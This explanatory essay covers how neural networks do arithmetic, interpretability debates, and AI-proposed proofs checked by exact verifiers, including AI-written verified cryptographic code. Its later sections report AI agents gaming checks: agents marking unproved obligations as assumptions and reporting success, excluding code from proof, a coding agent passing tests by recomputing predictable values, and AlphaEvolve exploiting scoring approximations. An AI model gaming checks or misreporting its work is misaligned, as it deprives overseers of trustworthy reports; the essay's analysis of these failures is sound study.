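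When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way to do the addition. A conventional program can print each step as it runs to record what it did, whereas a model's account of its own arithmetic is another prediction of text. In this case the account was wrong, although the answer was right.

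Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Understanding the result took a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of tens of words.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after studying several open models, including the older GPT-J. They found that the models did arithmetic with many crude rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics", rather than with a single procedure. A small share of the units each applied a rule, such as favouring answers between 150 and 180 when the numbers fitted a certain pattern, and together the rules usually produced the right answer.

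The next year, Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied GPT-J in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, but gave a much tidier account of its method. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a line that rises as it winds round, and argued that the models add by rotating it, much as the small network does. The two accounts probably conflict less than they seem to, because the helix winds round at several rates, one repeating every ten numbers and another every hundred. A unit that responds to the first will look like a rule about last digits, and one that responds to the second like a rule about rough size.

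But GPT-J does not add exactly. IAIFI, a physics and AI institute based at MIT, gives its accuracy on two-digit additions as 80.5 per cent. The small network had only one task, and the weight penalty kept pushing it towards the complete solution with the smallest weights. For a general language model, sums are a tiny part of the training text, and a rough rule already achieves most of the possible reduction in loss. This is probably why reducing error led to an exact function in the small network and a fairly good approximation in GPT-J.

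### Multiplication and long-range dependence

Multiplication is harder to learn than addition because each digit of the answer can depend on many more digits of the question. In a sum, a digit usually depends on the two digits in its own column and the two in the column to the right. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves sixteen products of single digits, and the fourth digit from the right in the answer depends on ten of them.

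In 2025 Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues asked why transformers so often fail at multi-digit multiplication. Under ordinary training, their network got stuck where small changes to its weights no longer helped, and it had not learned to combine digits that lie far apart. A network trained first on worked solutions, whose steps the researchers gradually removed, did learn to multiply. It stored products of pairs of digits and retrieved them later. Ordinary training also succeeded when Bai's team added a second loss that rewarded the network for keeping a running sum.

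So the network failed because gradient descent did not find the right method from the usual examples, although a network of this kind can represent it. The researchers could fix this because they knew how multiplication works and therefore which intermediate result to reward, whereas nobody has that knowledge for face recognition.

### A proof that training can reach exact addition

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent can train a neural network to do arithmetic exactly under certain conditions. Most earlier theory had shown either that suitable weights exist or that a trained network will probably be approximately right.

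Each of their networks' training examples is one local rule of binary addition, such as "if both digits in this place are 1, write 0 and carry 1 to the next place", rather than a question with its answer. To add 2 and 3 (10 and 11 in binary), the network applies the rules to every place at once. The right-hand place gets 0 + 1 = 1, and the next gets 1 + 1, which leaves 0 and carries 1, so the result is 101, or 5. For longer numbers, the program feeds the output back in until no carries remain.

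Pairs of ten-digit binary numbers make more than a million different addition problems, but 40 training examples, four for each place, are enough for all of them. The researchers encode the examples so that no rule interferes with another. They round the output to 0 or 1 after every pass, which keeps small errors from building up, much as picking the highest score does in the modular network. They also extend the proof to multiplication and to a single instruction, "subtract and branch if negative", which is enough to build any program.

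The theorem applies to two-layer networks in the limit of infinitely many units, and it holds with high probability for the average of a large enough group of them. The training data are pieces of a written algorithm, so someone must already know how to do the addition. The result shows that gradient descent doesn't in itself prevent a network from computing exactly. It doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary examples will learn to do so, and Bai's experiments suggest that it often won't.

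### What current models do with a long calculation

Language models in 2026 rarely need to compute a long product in one step. Asked for 4,728 × 3,956, a model can write out the partial products 14,184,000, 4,255,200, 236,400 and 28,368, then add them to get 18,703,968. Each step is small enough for the kind of internal shortcut Anthropic found, and the written results replace the products that Bai's successful network had to store internally. A model with access to a computer can instead write a line of code and run it.

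In the second case, a conventional program computes the exact answer. The learned part only has to recognise that the question requires multiplication and copy the numbers correctly. It can still get either step wrong, for instance by multiplying when the user described a division, and a proof that the multiplication program is correct would not reveal such errors.

### Whether a trained network is an algorithm

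*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the modular-addition network as having learned an algorithm. That seems natural, but every trained network is a finite list of definite operations, which raises the question of what separates this one from the others.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow carries an operation on some kind of data. A program implements the algorithm if it consists of that diagram with each arrow replaced by a smaller program. One program can therefore implement several algorithms. For example, a program for Euclid's algorithm that finds remainders by repeated subtraction implements both the version with subtraction and the more general version in which taking the remainder is a single operation.

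By this definition the full list of a network's matrix operations is already an algorithm. Seiller accepts that this is formally coherent but thinks it conflicts with the ordinary idea, in which an algorithm is something that people can understand and pass on. He leaves the definition as it is and adds a test of succinctness. A program P has a succinct algorithm A if

size(A) ≤ f(size(P))

where f is a function that grows more slowly than size itself, so that f(n)/n falls towards zero. The square root is one possible choice. A program of a million bits would then need an algorithm of at most a thousand bits.

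Seiller argues that the share of programs with a short algorithmic description tends to zero as programs get longer. There are 2 to the power 1,000,000 programs of a million bits, but fewer than 2 to the power 1,001 descriptions of at most a thousand bits. If each description yields one program, almost all of the million-bit programs have no description that short. He concludes that one should not expect a typical setting of a network's parameters to have a short algorithmic description.

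The modular-addition network seems to pass the test easily. At 32 bits per parameter, it takes up about 7.25 million bits, whose square root is about 2,700. The rotation method, including its five frequencies, fits into one line of Python of about 80 characters, or 640 bits.

The network follows the rotation method only approximately. The five waves account for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores, and 79 of its middle units do not fit the formula well. Seiller's definition does not cover approximate implementation. He leaves implementation "up to some error" for future work, and suggests that it might help explain how learning converges to an algorithm.

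The test is also too permissive, because a diagram with a single arrow labelled "add modulo 113" counts as an algorithm. Any program that gets all the sums right implements it, so a plain table of the 12,769 answers passes the test just as the network does, although nobody would say that the table contains a method. Excluding such cases would require limiting which operations count as a single step.

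The counting argument also has little bearing on networks that people train. It requires a fixed procedure that turns each algorithm into one program, as Seiller recognises, but a great many settings of the weights carry out the same rotation method. And training does not pick weights at random, since the penalty on large weights moved this network from memorised answers towards a method with a short description.

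It is reasonable not to expect a yes-or-no answer for most networks. In practice, it matters more how short a description can be while still predicting the network's outputs. For modular addition, a one-line description predicts every output, while for Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers have short descriptions of some of what happens on some prompts.

### Grown or built

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credited to his co-founder Chris Olah. He compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results. He thought it unacceptable for society to remain ignorant of how such powerful systems work, and hoped that interpretability could detect most of their problems by 2027.

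The comparison is partly apt. Nobody at Anthropic decided that Haiku should add by estimating and looking up last digits, and researchers had to discover that it does. But the modular network was grown too, and people can now understand how it works. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that engineers likewise ran steam engines long before anyone understood them, and that the effort to understand them led to thermodynamics.

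In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that large networks are already far more readable than his field had assumed. Researchers had thought networks were hard to read because some neurons, the units in a network's middle layers, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If that is right, researchers have to separate those concepts before they can study the network, usually by training a second model to approximate it.

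In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that he and others misread the evidence. The cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which both cats' faces and car fronts have. He attributes most remaining puzzles to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect neighbouring things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as a single one for many kinds of car, but these did not mix unrelated things.

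His evidence for language models is more preliminary. He treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate poles. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related ones. In 2023 his project at OpenAI rated only 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable.

The blogger thezvi cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures do not measure the same thing. A fairer comparison uses the same model both times. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 per cent figure, and now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Some of that increase comes from better tools, and some may come from a looser definition of "one meaning", as Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability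 at Google DeepMind, complained. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Nanda's other, more important objection is that a network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, one that looks harmless could have a very different effect when it is active together with another. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

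Goodfire followed the essay with measurements of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron outputs they examined raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. From the description alone, another model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

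A 2.9 per cent rise in loss is not trivial. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, training with 43 per cent less compute would raise it by about the same amount. Removing everything the explanation left out improved the results in the modular network but worsened them here, so the remaining neurons cannot be the whole explanation.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same allowance for extra loss. The share of neurons that a model must keep falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent across Google's Gemma 3 family. But the total number of neurons grows much faster, so the number needed to predict one token rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every one had a clear label, a person could not follow 286,000 outputs the way Nanda's team followed five frequencies.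 Cammarata argues that the work can be automated, and that each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can mean. That may be right, in which case people will rely on AI systems to work out what other AI systems compute.

### Whether reliability is enough

Most users of a network will never see an explanation of its answer, and many answers have none. A theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 covers such cases. He argued that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing any optics. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow. They held that a researcher may believe a simulation's result if there is good evidence that the method is reliable, such as tests against known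 cases and a record of past success.

Laurence BonJour had offered a counterexample in 1980. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is one, or that clairvoyance is possible. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief unjustified because, from Norman's own point of view, it is only a hunch. The case is a reason not to trust an untested network that happens to be accurate. It is a much weaker reason not to trust a network whose users know its test results, since Norman's belief would be much better justified if somebody had checked his last thousand visions and told him the results.

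Medicine already largely works this way. The philosopher Alex London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades, with good evidence that it relieved pain, before anyone knew how. He argued that careful tests of accuracy should also count for more than explanations when doctors use AI.

A harder problem for reliabilism is specifying which process has to be reliable. GPT-J might be right about 80 per cent of two-digit sums, much less often about longer ones, and nearly always about sums below ten. All three figures describe the process that produced a given answer, and reliabilism does not specify which one should determine whether to believe it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called this the generality problem in 1998. Held-out tests have a similar problem, because their results carry over only to inputs of the same kind and the tests do not define what counts as the same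 kind.

An explanation of how a model computes can help people predict where it will fail. Somebody who knows that Haiku gets the last digit of a sum from a table and estimates the rest can catch an error of ten with a quick estimate of their own. Knowing a drug's mechanism similarly helps a doctor guess which untested patients might react badly. A good record seems enough to justify believing a model's answers on inputs like the tested ones, but for other inputs people need some understanding of how the model produces its answers. That understanding has to come from studies like Anthropic's, because Haiku's own explanation of 36 + 59 included carrying a 1, a step it never used, and would have led people to check the wrong thing.

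## 2022 to 2026: learned systems that find exact algorithms, and the proofs that check them

People can safely use an answer from an unreliable source if they can check the answer itself. Suppose a language model has to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051. It may suggest several wrong pairs before it suggests 83 and 97, but a one-line conventional program can check each pair by multiplying it, and nobody needs to know how the model works. The model is the proposer, and the program is an exact checker, which accepts an answer only if it meets the specification.

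If each suggestion is right with probability p, independently of the others, the search takes 1/p suggestions on average. The model always makes a first suggestion, and with probability 1 − p the search starts over, so the expected number E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. A model that is right a quarter of the time needs four tries on average, and one that is right 1 per cent of the time needs a hundred. Every accepted answer is correct in both cases, so a worse model needs more computing but gives equally reliable results.

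This works only if the checker is exact. Suppose the model is right 1 per cent of the time and the checker accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are right, and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones also pass, so about half the accepted answers are wrong.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same and is greater than zero. A model may repeat the same mistake on every try, and no number of tries will produce a proof of a false statement. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a four-stage process for writing a program and its proof, from the first draft of the code to the last step of the proof. If each try at a stage succeeds with probability δ and a failure repeats only that stage, the process takes 4/δ tries on average. When δ is a half, that is 8 tries, compared with 30 if every failure meant starting again from the first stage. The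 paper's 90,000 trials matched the formula, but they were simulations that assumed a constant δ, so they do not show that real models behave this way.

### Faster ways to multiply matrices

In October 2022 DeepMind published results from AlphaTensor, a learned system that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The school method uses eight multiplications to multiply the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) by the matrix with rows (e, f) and (g, h). In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. Two of his products are a × (f − h) and (a + b) × h. Their sum is af − ah + ah + bh, or af + bh, which is the top right entry of the answer. Both products also help to produce other entries, and this reuse saves a multiplication. Anyone can check the other entries for all possible numbers with the same algebra.

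The method still works if the entries are themselves grids, so multiplying two 4 by 4 grids takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

AlphaTensor treats the search for such methods as a game. For 4 by 4 grids, the position is a table of 4,096 numbers that records which products each entry of the answer needs. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication from the table. When every number is zero, the moves form a method with one multiplication per move, and the method is certain to be correct because the subtractions are exact. DeepMind's researchers designed the game and its scoring, in which every move loses a point. The neural network that suggests the moves learned from its own earlier games. In arithmetic that has only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, it found a method for 4 by 4 grids that uses 47 multiplications.

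AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for programs instead of moves. A language model suggests changes to a program, a conventional evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions are changed further. One of these programs found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It used gradient descent to look for coefficients that satisfy the required equations, then rounded each one to a nearby whole or half number, so that 0.4998 would become 0.5. Gradient descent only had to get close enough for rounding to give an exact solution, which exact arithmetic then confirmed.

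Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, and reported that the new rule recovered 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity on average. Google measured this, first in a simulator and then in use, because there is no exact specification of a good assignment to check the rule against. Even in mathematics, a checker can be too loose. Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems in 2025 and reported that it sometimes exploited approximations in the scoring program instead of solving the problem.

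### An algorithm too slow to test

In October 2026 the proposals were whole proofs, and Lean checked them. The problem was 3-satisfiability (3-SAT), which asks whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. With n variables, trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The best earlier methods took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n), which for 100 variables is about 420 billion instead of 10³⁰.

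In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in about 2^(cn) steps. If it is true, better algorithms might lower the best known constant, 0.386, but never below c.

The notation 2^o(n) describes a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so that the exponent divided by n eventually falls below any c. The new algorithms have this property. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, gives the bound as 2^O(n/√log n) when the number of clauses grows in proportion to n. The O stands for an unstated constant multiplier. With a multiplier of 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent shrinks relative to n as follows:

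| n | √log₂ n | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 65,536 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 to the power 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

Both algorithms count solutions instead of looking for one. For example, the clauses of the formula "a or b" and "not b or c" share only b. If b is false, a must be true and c can be either, which gives two solutions. If b is true, a can be either and c must be true, which gives two more. Each clause has a table of counts, one for each value of b. Multiplying the two clauses' counts for each value of b and adding the products gives the total, 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

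In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) explains how Anthropic's algorithm reduces the counting to one large sum of this kind over K tables, every two of which share some bits. Adding up every combination of shared bits would take far too long, so the algorithm rewrites the condition that the tables agree on those bits as a sum of terms, some negative. It can compute each term quickly using an order of summation suited to that term. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the result.

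The square root in the bound comes from this repetition. Each level squares K, which doubles log K, and in the best version also multiplies the exponent by 1/√2. After t levels starting from K = 2, log₂ K is 2ᵗ and the exponent is (1/√2)ᵗ = 1/√(log₂ K) times its original size.

The speedup grows so slowly with n that the algorithm is useless in practice. If the hidden multiplier is 100, the exponent falls below 0.386n only when √log₂ n passes 259, which requires n to be about 2 to the power 67,000. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin calculated that, after several improvements, Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best earlier ones at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses for counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, and at an estimated 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables for 3-SAT in general. OpenAI's algorithm overtakes them at even larger sizes.

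The new algorithms are faster only on inputs too large for any computer to store. A benchmark or held-out test would rank them last, so the evidence that they are faster has to be a proof.

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their results on 26 October. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI said that its model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm, also on 16 October, with no human input. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT then agreed to help organise a review by independent experts, though they wrote that their part should not count as certification.

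Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it does. They do this by reading the definitions of a formula, a machine and a step, which is much less work than reading the proof. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its manuscript. The exponent in the Lean version has a factor of (log log n)² where the manuscript has log log n. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but Lean has not checked the stronger one.

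A larger mismatch arose with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper, so Lean had never checked the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, by a different route.

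A verified proof may also leave experts without an explanation. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that he would have preferred a human discoverer "who could explain their thought process". In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for believing another recent AI proof, of a conjecture he co-proposed. It has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone over it and understood it. The certificate alone is enough to believe the theorem, but people need to understand the proof to use its ideas elsewhere.

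Hundreds of papers had proved that other problems are hard if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true. Those proofs are still valid, but they rest on a false assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker assumption supports slightly weaker versions of the usual results. The weaker assumption is that no 3-SAT algorithm runs in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^c for every such c.

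### The cheapest network

Christofides's method for the travelling salesman problem begins with the shortest network of links that connects all the cities, known as a minimum spanning tree. In 1956, Joseph Kruskal gave a simple exact method for finding one. It sorts the links by length, then accepts each in turn unless its two ends are already connected. With links AB of length 1, BC of 2, AC of 3, CD of 4 and BD of 5, the method accepts AB and BC, skips AC, and accepts CD, connecting all four cities with a total length of 7.

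Sorting a million links takes about 20 million comparisons, and the number of comparisons per link grows with the length of the list. Computer scientists wanted a linear-time algorithm, one that never needs more than a fixed number of steps per link. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found one that is linear on average over its own random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close to linear time without using randomness.

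On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which closes the gap. According to their account, quoted in Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them. They checked the proof in the traditional way, and their simplified version makes it easier for others to do the same.

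A user can also check a single result without relying on a proof of the algorithm. A spanning tree is the cheapest possible if every link left out costs at least as much as the most expensive link on the tree path between its ends. In the example, the omitted link AC costs 3, and the most expensive link on the path through B costs 2. The omitted link BD costs 5, and the most expensive link on the path through C costs 4. Conventional programs can do this check in linear time too, but it only shows that one answer is right. Only a proof can establish that the algorithm runs in linear time on every possible network, because there are infinitely many.

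The result also seems to settle the running time of a spanning-tree algorithm that Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published in 2002. They proved that their algorithm was as fast as any could be, up to a constant factor, but did not know how fast that was. If the new algorithm uses edge weights only by comparing them, as the open problem required, then the 2002 algorithm also runs in linear time.

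### Exact algorithms that start from a learned guess

An exact algorithm can also use a learned guess. To find an entry in a sorted list of a million, binary search compares the target with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. Each comparison halves the list, so 20 are always enough, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

If a model trained on the list predicts where the target is, the program looks there first. If the target must be further along, the program looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places past the prediction, until it has passed the target or reached the end of the list. It then does an ordinary binary search in the last gap. If the prediction is 6 places too low, the program makes five comparisons, at the predicted place and at distances 1, 2, 4 and 8. This leaves the three places between the last two, which need at most two more comparisons,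 so the total is at most seven.

| How far off the prediction is | Most comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 300 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 21 |
| 600,000 | 40 |
| No prediction, ordinary binary search | 20 |

The program finds the right entry however bad the model is, because every step that discards part of the list relies on a comparison. A bad model at most doubles the usual search time. A programmer can reduce that loss by abandoning the prediction after distance 8 and running an ordinary search on the rest, which takes at most 25 comparisons in all. However, a prediction 300 places off then no longer helps. For the database networks with a proved limit on their error, the program does not need to double its search distance. If the limit is 100 places either way, it searches 201 places with at most eight comparisons.

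Researchers call this approach algorithms with predictions. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Reimagines the Building Blocks of Computing* traces much of the recent interest to a 2018 paper by Tim Kraska of MIT and a team at Google, which included a learned version of the Bloom filter. A Bloom filter is a compressed list. A company might use one to block dangerous websites because it never lets through a site on the list, although it also blocks a few harmless ones. In the learned version, a neural network first checks each web address and blocks those that look dangerous. A Bloom filter then stores only the listed addresses that the network misses. If the network catches 600,000 addresses out of a million, the filter stores only 400,000 and can be much smaller.

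The filter holds every listed site that the network misses, so no listed site gets through, however well or badly the network has learned. The share of harmless sites that the system blocks depends on which sites people visit, so it can only be measured. Michael Mitzenmacher of Harvard worked out the theory in 2019 and showed that putting another Bloom filter in front of the network improves the design.

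### Programs with proofs

In most attempts to apply propose-and-check to ordinary software, a language model writes both a program and its proof. In *Verifiability*, a blog post of November 2025, Karpathy argued that conventional programming automates tasks that people can specify, while training automates tasks whose results a program can verify. If a program can score each attempt automatically, a model can make many attempts and train on the results. He thought this explained why models were improving faster at mathematics and code than at tasks that need judgement. A proof checker is a very good source of such scores because it never accepts a wrong proof.

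The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, argues for proof with a calculation he credits to Dijkstra. If each module of a program is correct with probability 99.9 per cent, independently of the others, a program of 1,000 modules has only a 37 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and one of 5,000 modules has less than a 1 per cent chance. Proving each module correct removes this compounding. Meyer exempts demonstrations and small personal programs from the argument. The figures exaggerate the practical problem for most software, which has faults that its users can live with, but they are a fair warning about a flight control system.

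Meyer warned that writing a formal specification is about as hard as writing a program. He proposed that AI tools suggest specifications as well as code, and that people refine the two together, using a proof tool to find where the code and specifications disagree.

Success rates have risen quickly. Dantas and colleagues cite a 2023 system that, combined with an older tool, proved 65.7 per cent of a set of theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested whether language models could write a program and a proof for each of 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of those in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny's automatic solvers fill in many of the steps that a Lean proof must include. On the simpler task of supplying only the proof in Dafny, the best result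 had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

By 2026 the work was easy enough for a student assignment. In Brown University's *Return to Moravia* (2026), students have Claude translate their own version of Kruskal's algorithm into Lean and then work towards a proof. Lean can be used to prove things only about programs that always finish, so the students also have to argue that theirs does, a step that Hoare's rules left to the programmer.

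### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of such work. Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, had AI coding agents write encryption and secure-messaging software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada suited to formal proof. The agents ran first on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote none of the code or proofs.

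GNATprove turns each claim about a program into small logical statements called proof obligations, such as that an index into a table of 64 entries always lies between 0 and 63. Automatic solvers try to prove each obligation. When they fail, the agent gets an error message, often with a counterexample, and changes the code or adds a helpful intermediate claim. Two obligations were too hard for the solvers, so the agent proved them in Isabelle. The whole collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 obligations, and GNATprove accounted for all of them. About a tenth of the obligations belong to one module that a person wrote.

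The proofs vary a lot in strength. For the standard hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange method, they show that the program computes the intended function. For all the ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers and all the communication protocols, they show only that the program never overflows a number, reads outside a table or uses a value before it is set, so the program could still compute the wrong result.

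This happened in FrodoKEM, a method meant to withstand quantum computers. It hides a message by spreading its bits over 64 numbers. The smallest version has a 128-bit message, so each number carries two bits. The larger versions have 192-bit and 256-bit messages, so each number must carry three or four. The agent's encoder always used two. All its obligations passed because none of them specified how many bits each number should carry, and the smallest version also passed the official test examples. The fault appeared only when Philipp's process ran the official examples for the larger versions.

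A second fault was in the agent's implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. The standard derives each key by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the second and third. Every proof obligation again passed. The opening exchange also worked, because it does not use those keys, but the connection failed at the first encrypted message to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the same agent had written both ends of the connection, both would presumably have contained the same swap and communicated without error.

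The agents also weakened the checks. Early on, one agent could not prove some obligations, so it marked them as assumptions and reported success. GNATprove accepts assumptions without proof. Philipp noticed and forbade this in the agents' instructions. The agents then excluded code from proof in many places. No automatic rule could ban this, because it is sometimes legitimate. In terms of the earlier calculation, these workarounds turned an exact checker into one that passes some wrong answers.

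Philipp estimates that this way of working takes 20 to 40 times less human time than working by hand. The estimate is based on one comparison, in which a junior developer took about six weeks to produce a similar FrodoKEM program and proof, while the agents needed about six hours of supervision. The saving may be smaller compared with a more experienced developer, but even a fivefold saving would make proof worthwhile for much more software. Philipp also let an agent try for a few hours to prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, but gave up because no check could show whether it was making progress.

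### When the specification is the weak point

Once a checker verifies the proof, any remaining mistakes tend to be in the specification. For example, a programmer might specify only that a sorting program's output must be in increasing order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, and the proof is short. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same entries as the input.

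Krentsel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent produced a version that was six times as fast and passed every correctness test. The values in the tests followed a predictable pattern, and the new version recomputed them on demand instead of saving them. The researchers admit they never thought to write down that a store must save the values it is given. It would have been simple to specify that the program must return the last value saved, for every possible value. Trying to prove that the new version does this would have failed and exposed the trick.

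Propose-and-check therefore works best where the specification is much shorter than the solution. The requirement for AlphaTensor fits on one line, and the statement about 3-SAT needs about a page of definitions. The standard for TLS 1.3, which protects most web traffic and was implemented by Philipp's agents, is 160 pages of English. Someone would have to translate those pages into logic before a proof could cover them, and might misread a rule, as the agent did with SSH keys. Independent implementations and official test examples help because the people who made them are unlikely to have misread the same sentence in the same way.

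Shaw adds that data matters as much as code and gets less checking. Her example is the flawed configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The company had validated the program's code that February, and the July update contained only data. The example supports her point less than it seems to, because the program crashed when it read outside a table. A proof like Philipp's that it never does so, whatever file it receives, would have prevented the crash.

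Other requirements are harder to state. Philipp's messaging program has windows and a keyboard interface, and no proof obligation covers whether these feel smooth to use. Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the first, because people often discover what they want only by using a program. After release, people watch the program's behaviour, revise the requirements or the assumptions about its surroundings, and run the agents again. Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgement to become one of the main bottlenecks as code becomes easier to produce.

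Proofs that take less work to produce weaken Shaw's case for "sufficient correctness" where somebody has already published an exact standard, as with encryption. They help little with her other example, a chemical plant that moved all its readings into a new central control room and got less control than expected. Experienced operators had been noticing trouble from small changes in smell and sound as they walked around the plant, and nobody had listed those changes among the things the control room needed to show.

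## 2025 to 2026: correcting behaviour that came from training

Nobody has written an exact standard for giving advice, holding a conversation or carrying out a week of research, so developers can't use a proof to find a language model's mistakes in these tasks. When the model misbehaves, they have to change the model itself.

### Changing a line and changing a weight

A programmer who typed x × x instead of x + x can find the line, correct it and rerun the tests or the proof, and anyone can read what changed.

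The doubling model that learned from two noisy measurements has no such line, because it only multiplies every input by w, which is 1.94. Suppose a customer complains that the model gives 5.82 for an input of 3, while the customer's instrument reads 7. The programmer can add the pair (3, 7) as a training example and take one more step of gradient descent. The loss on that example is (3w − 7)², and its slope at w = 1.94 is 2 × 3 × (5.82 − 7), or −7.08. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.354 to 2.294.

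| Input | Answer before | Answer after | True double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 2.294 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 4.588 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.82 | 6.882 | 6 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 22.94 | 20 |

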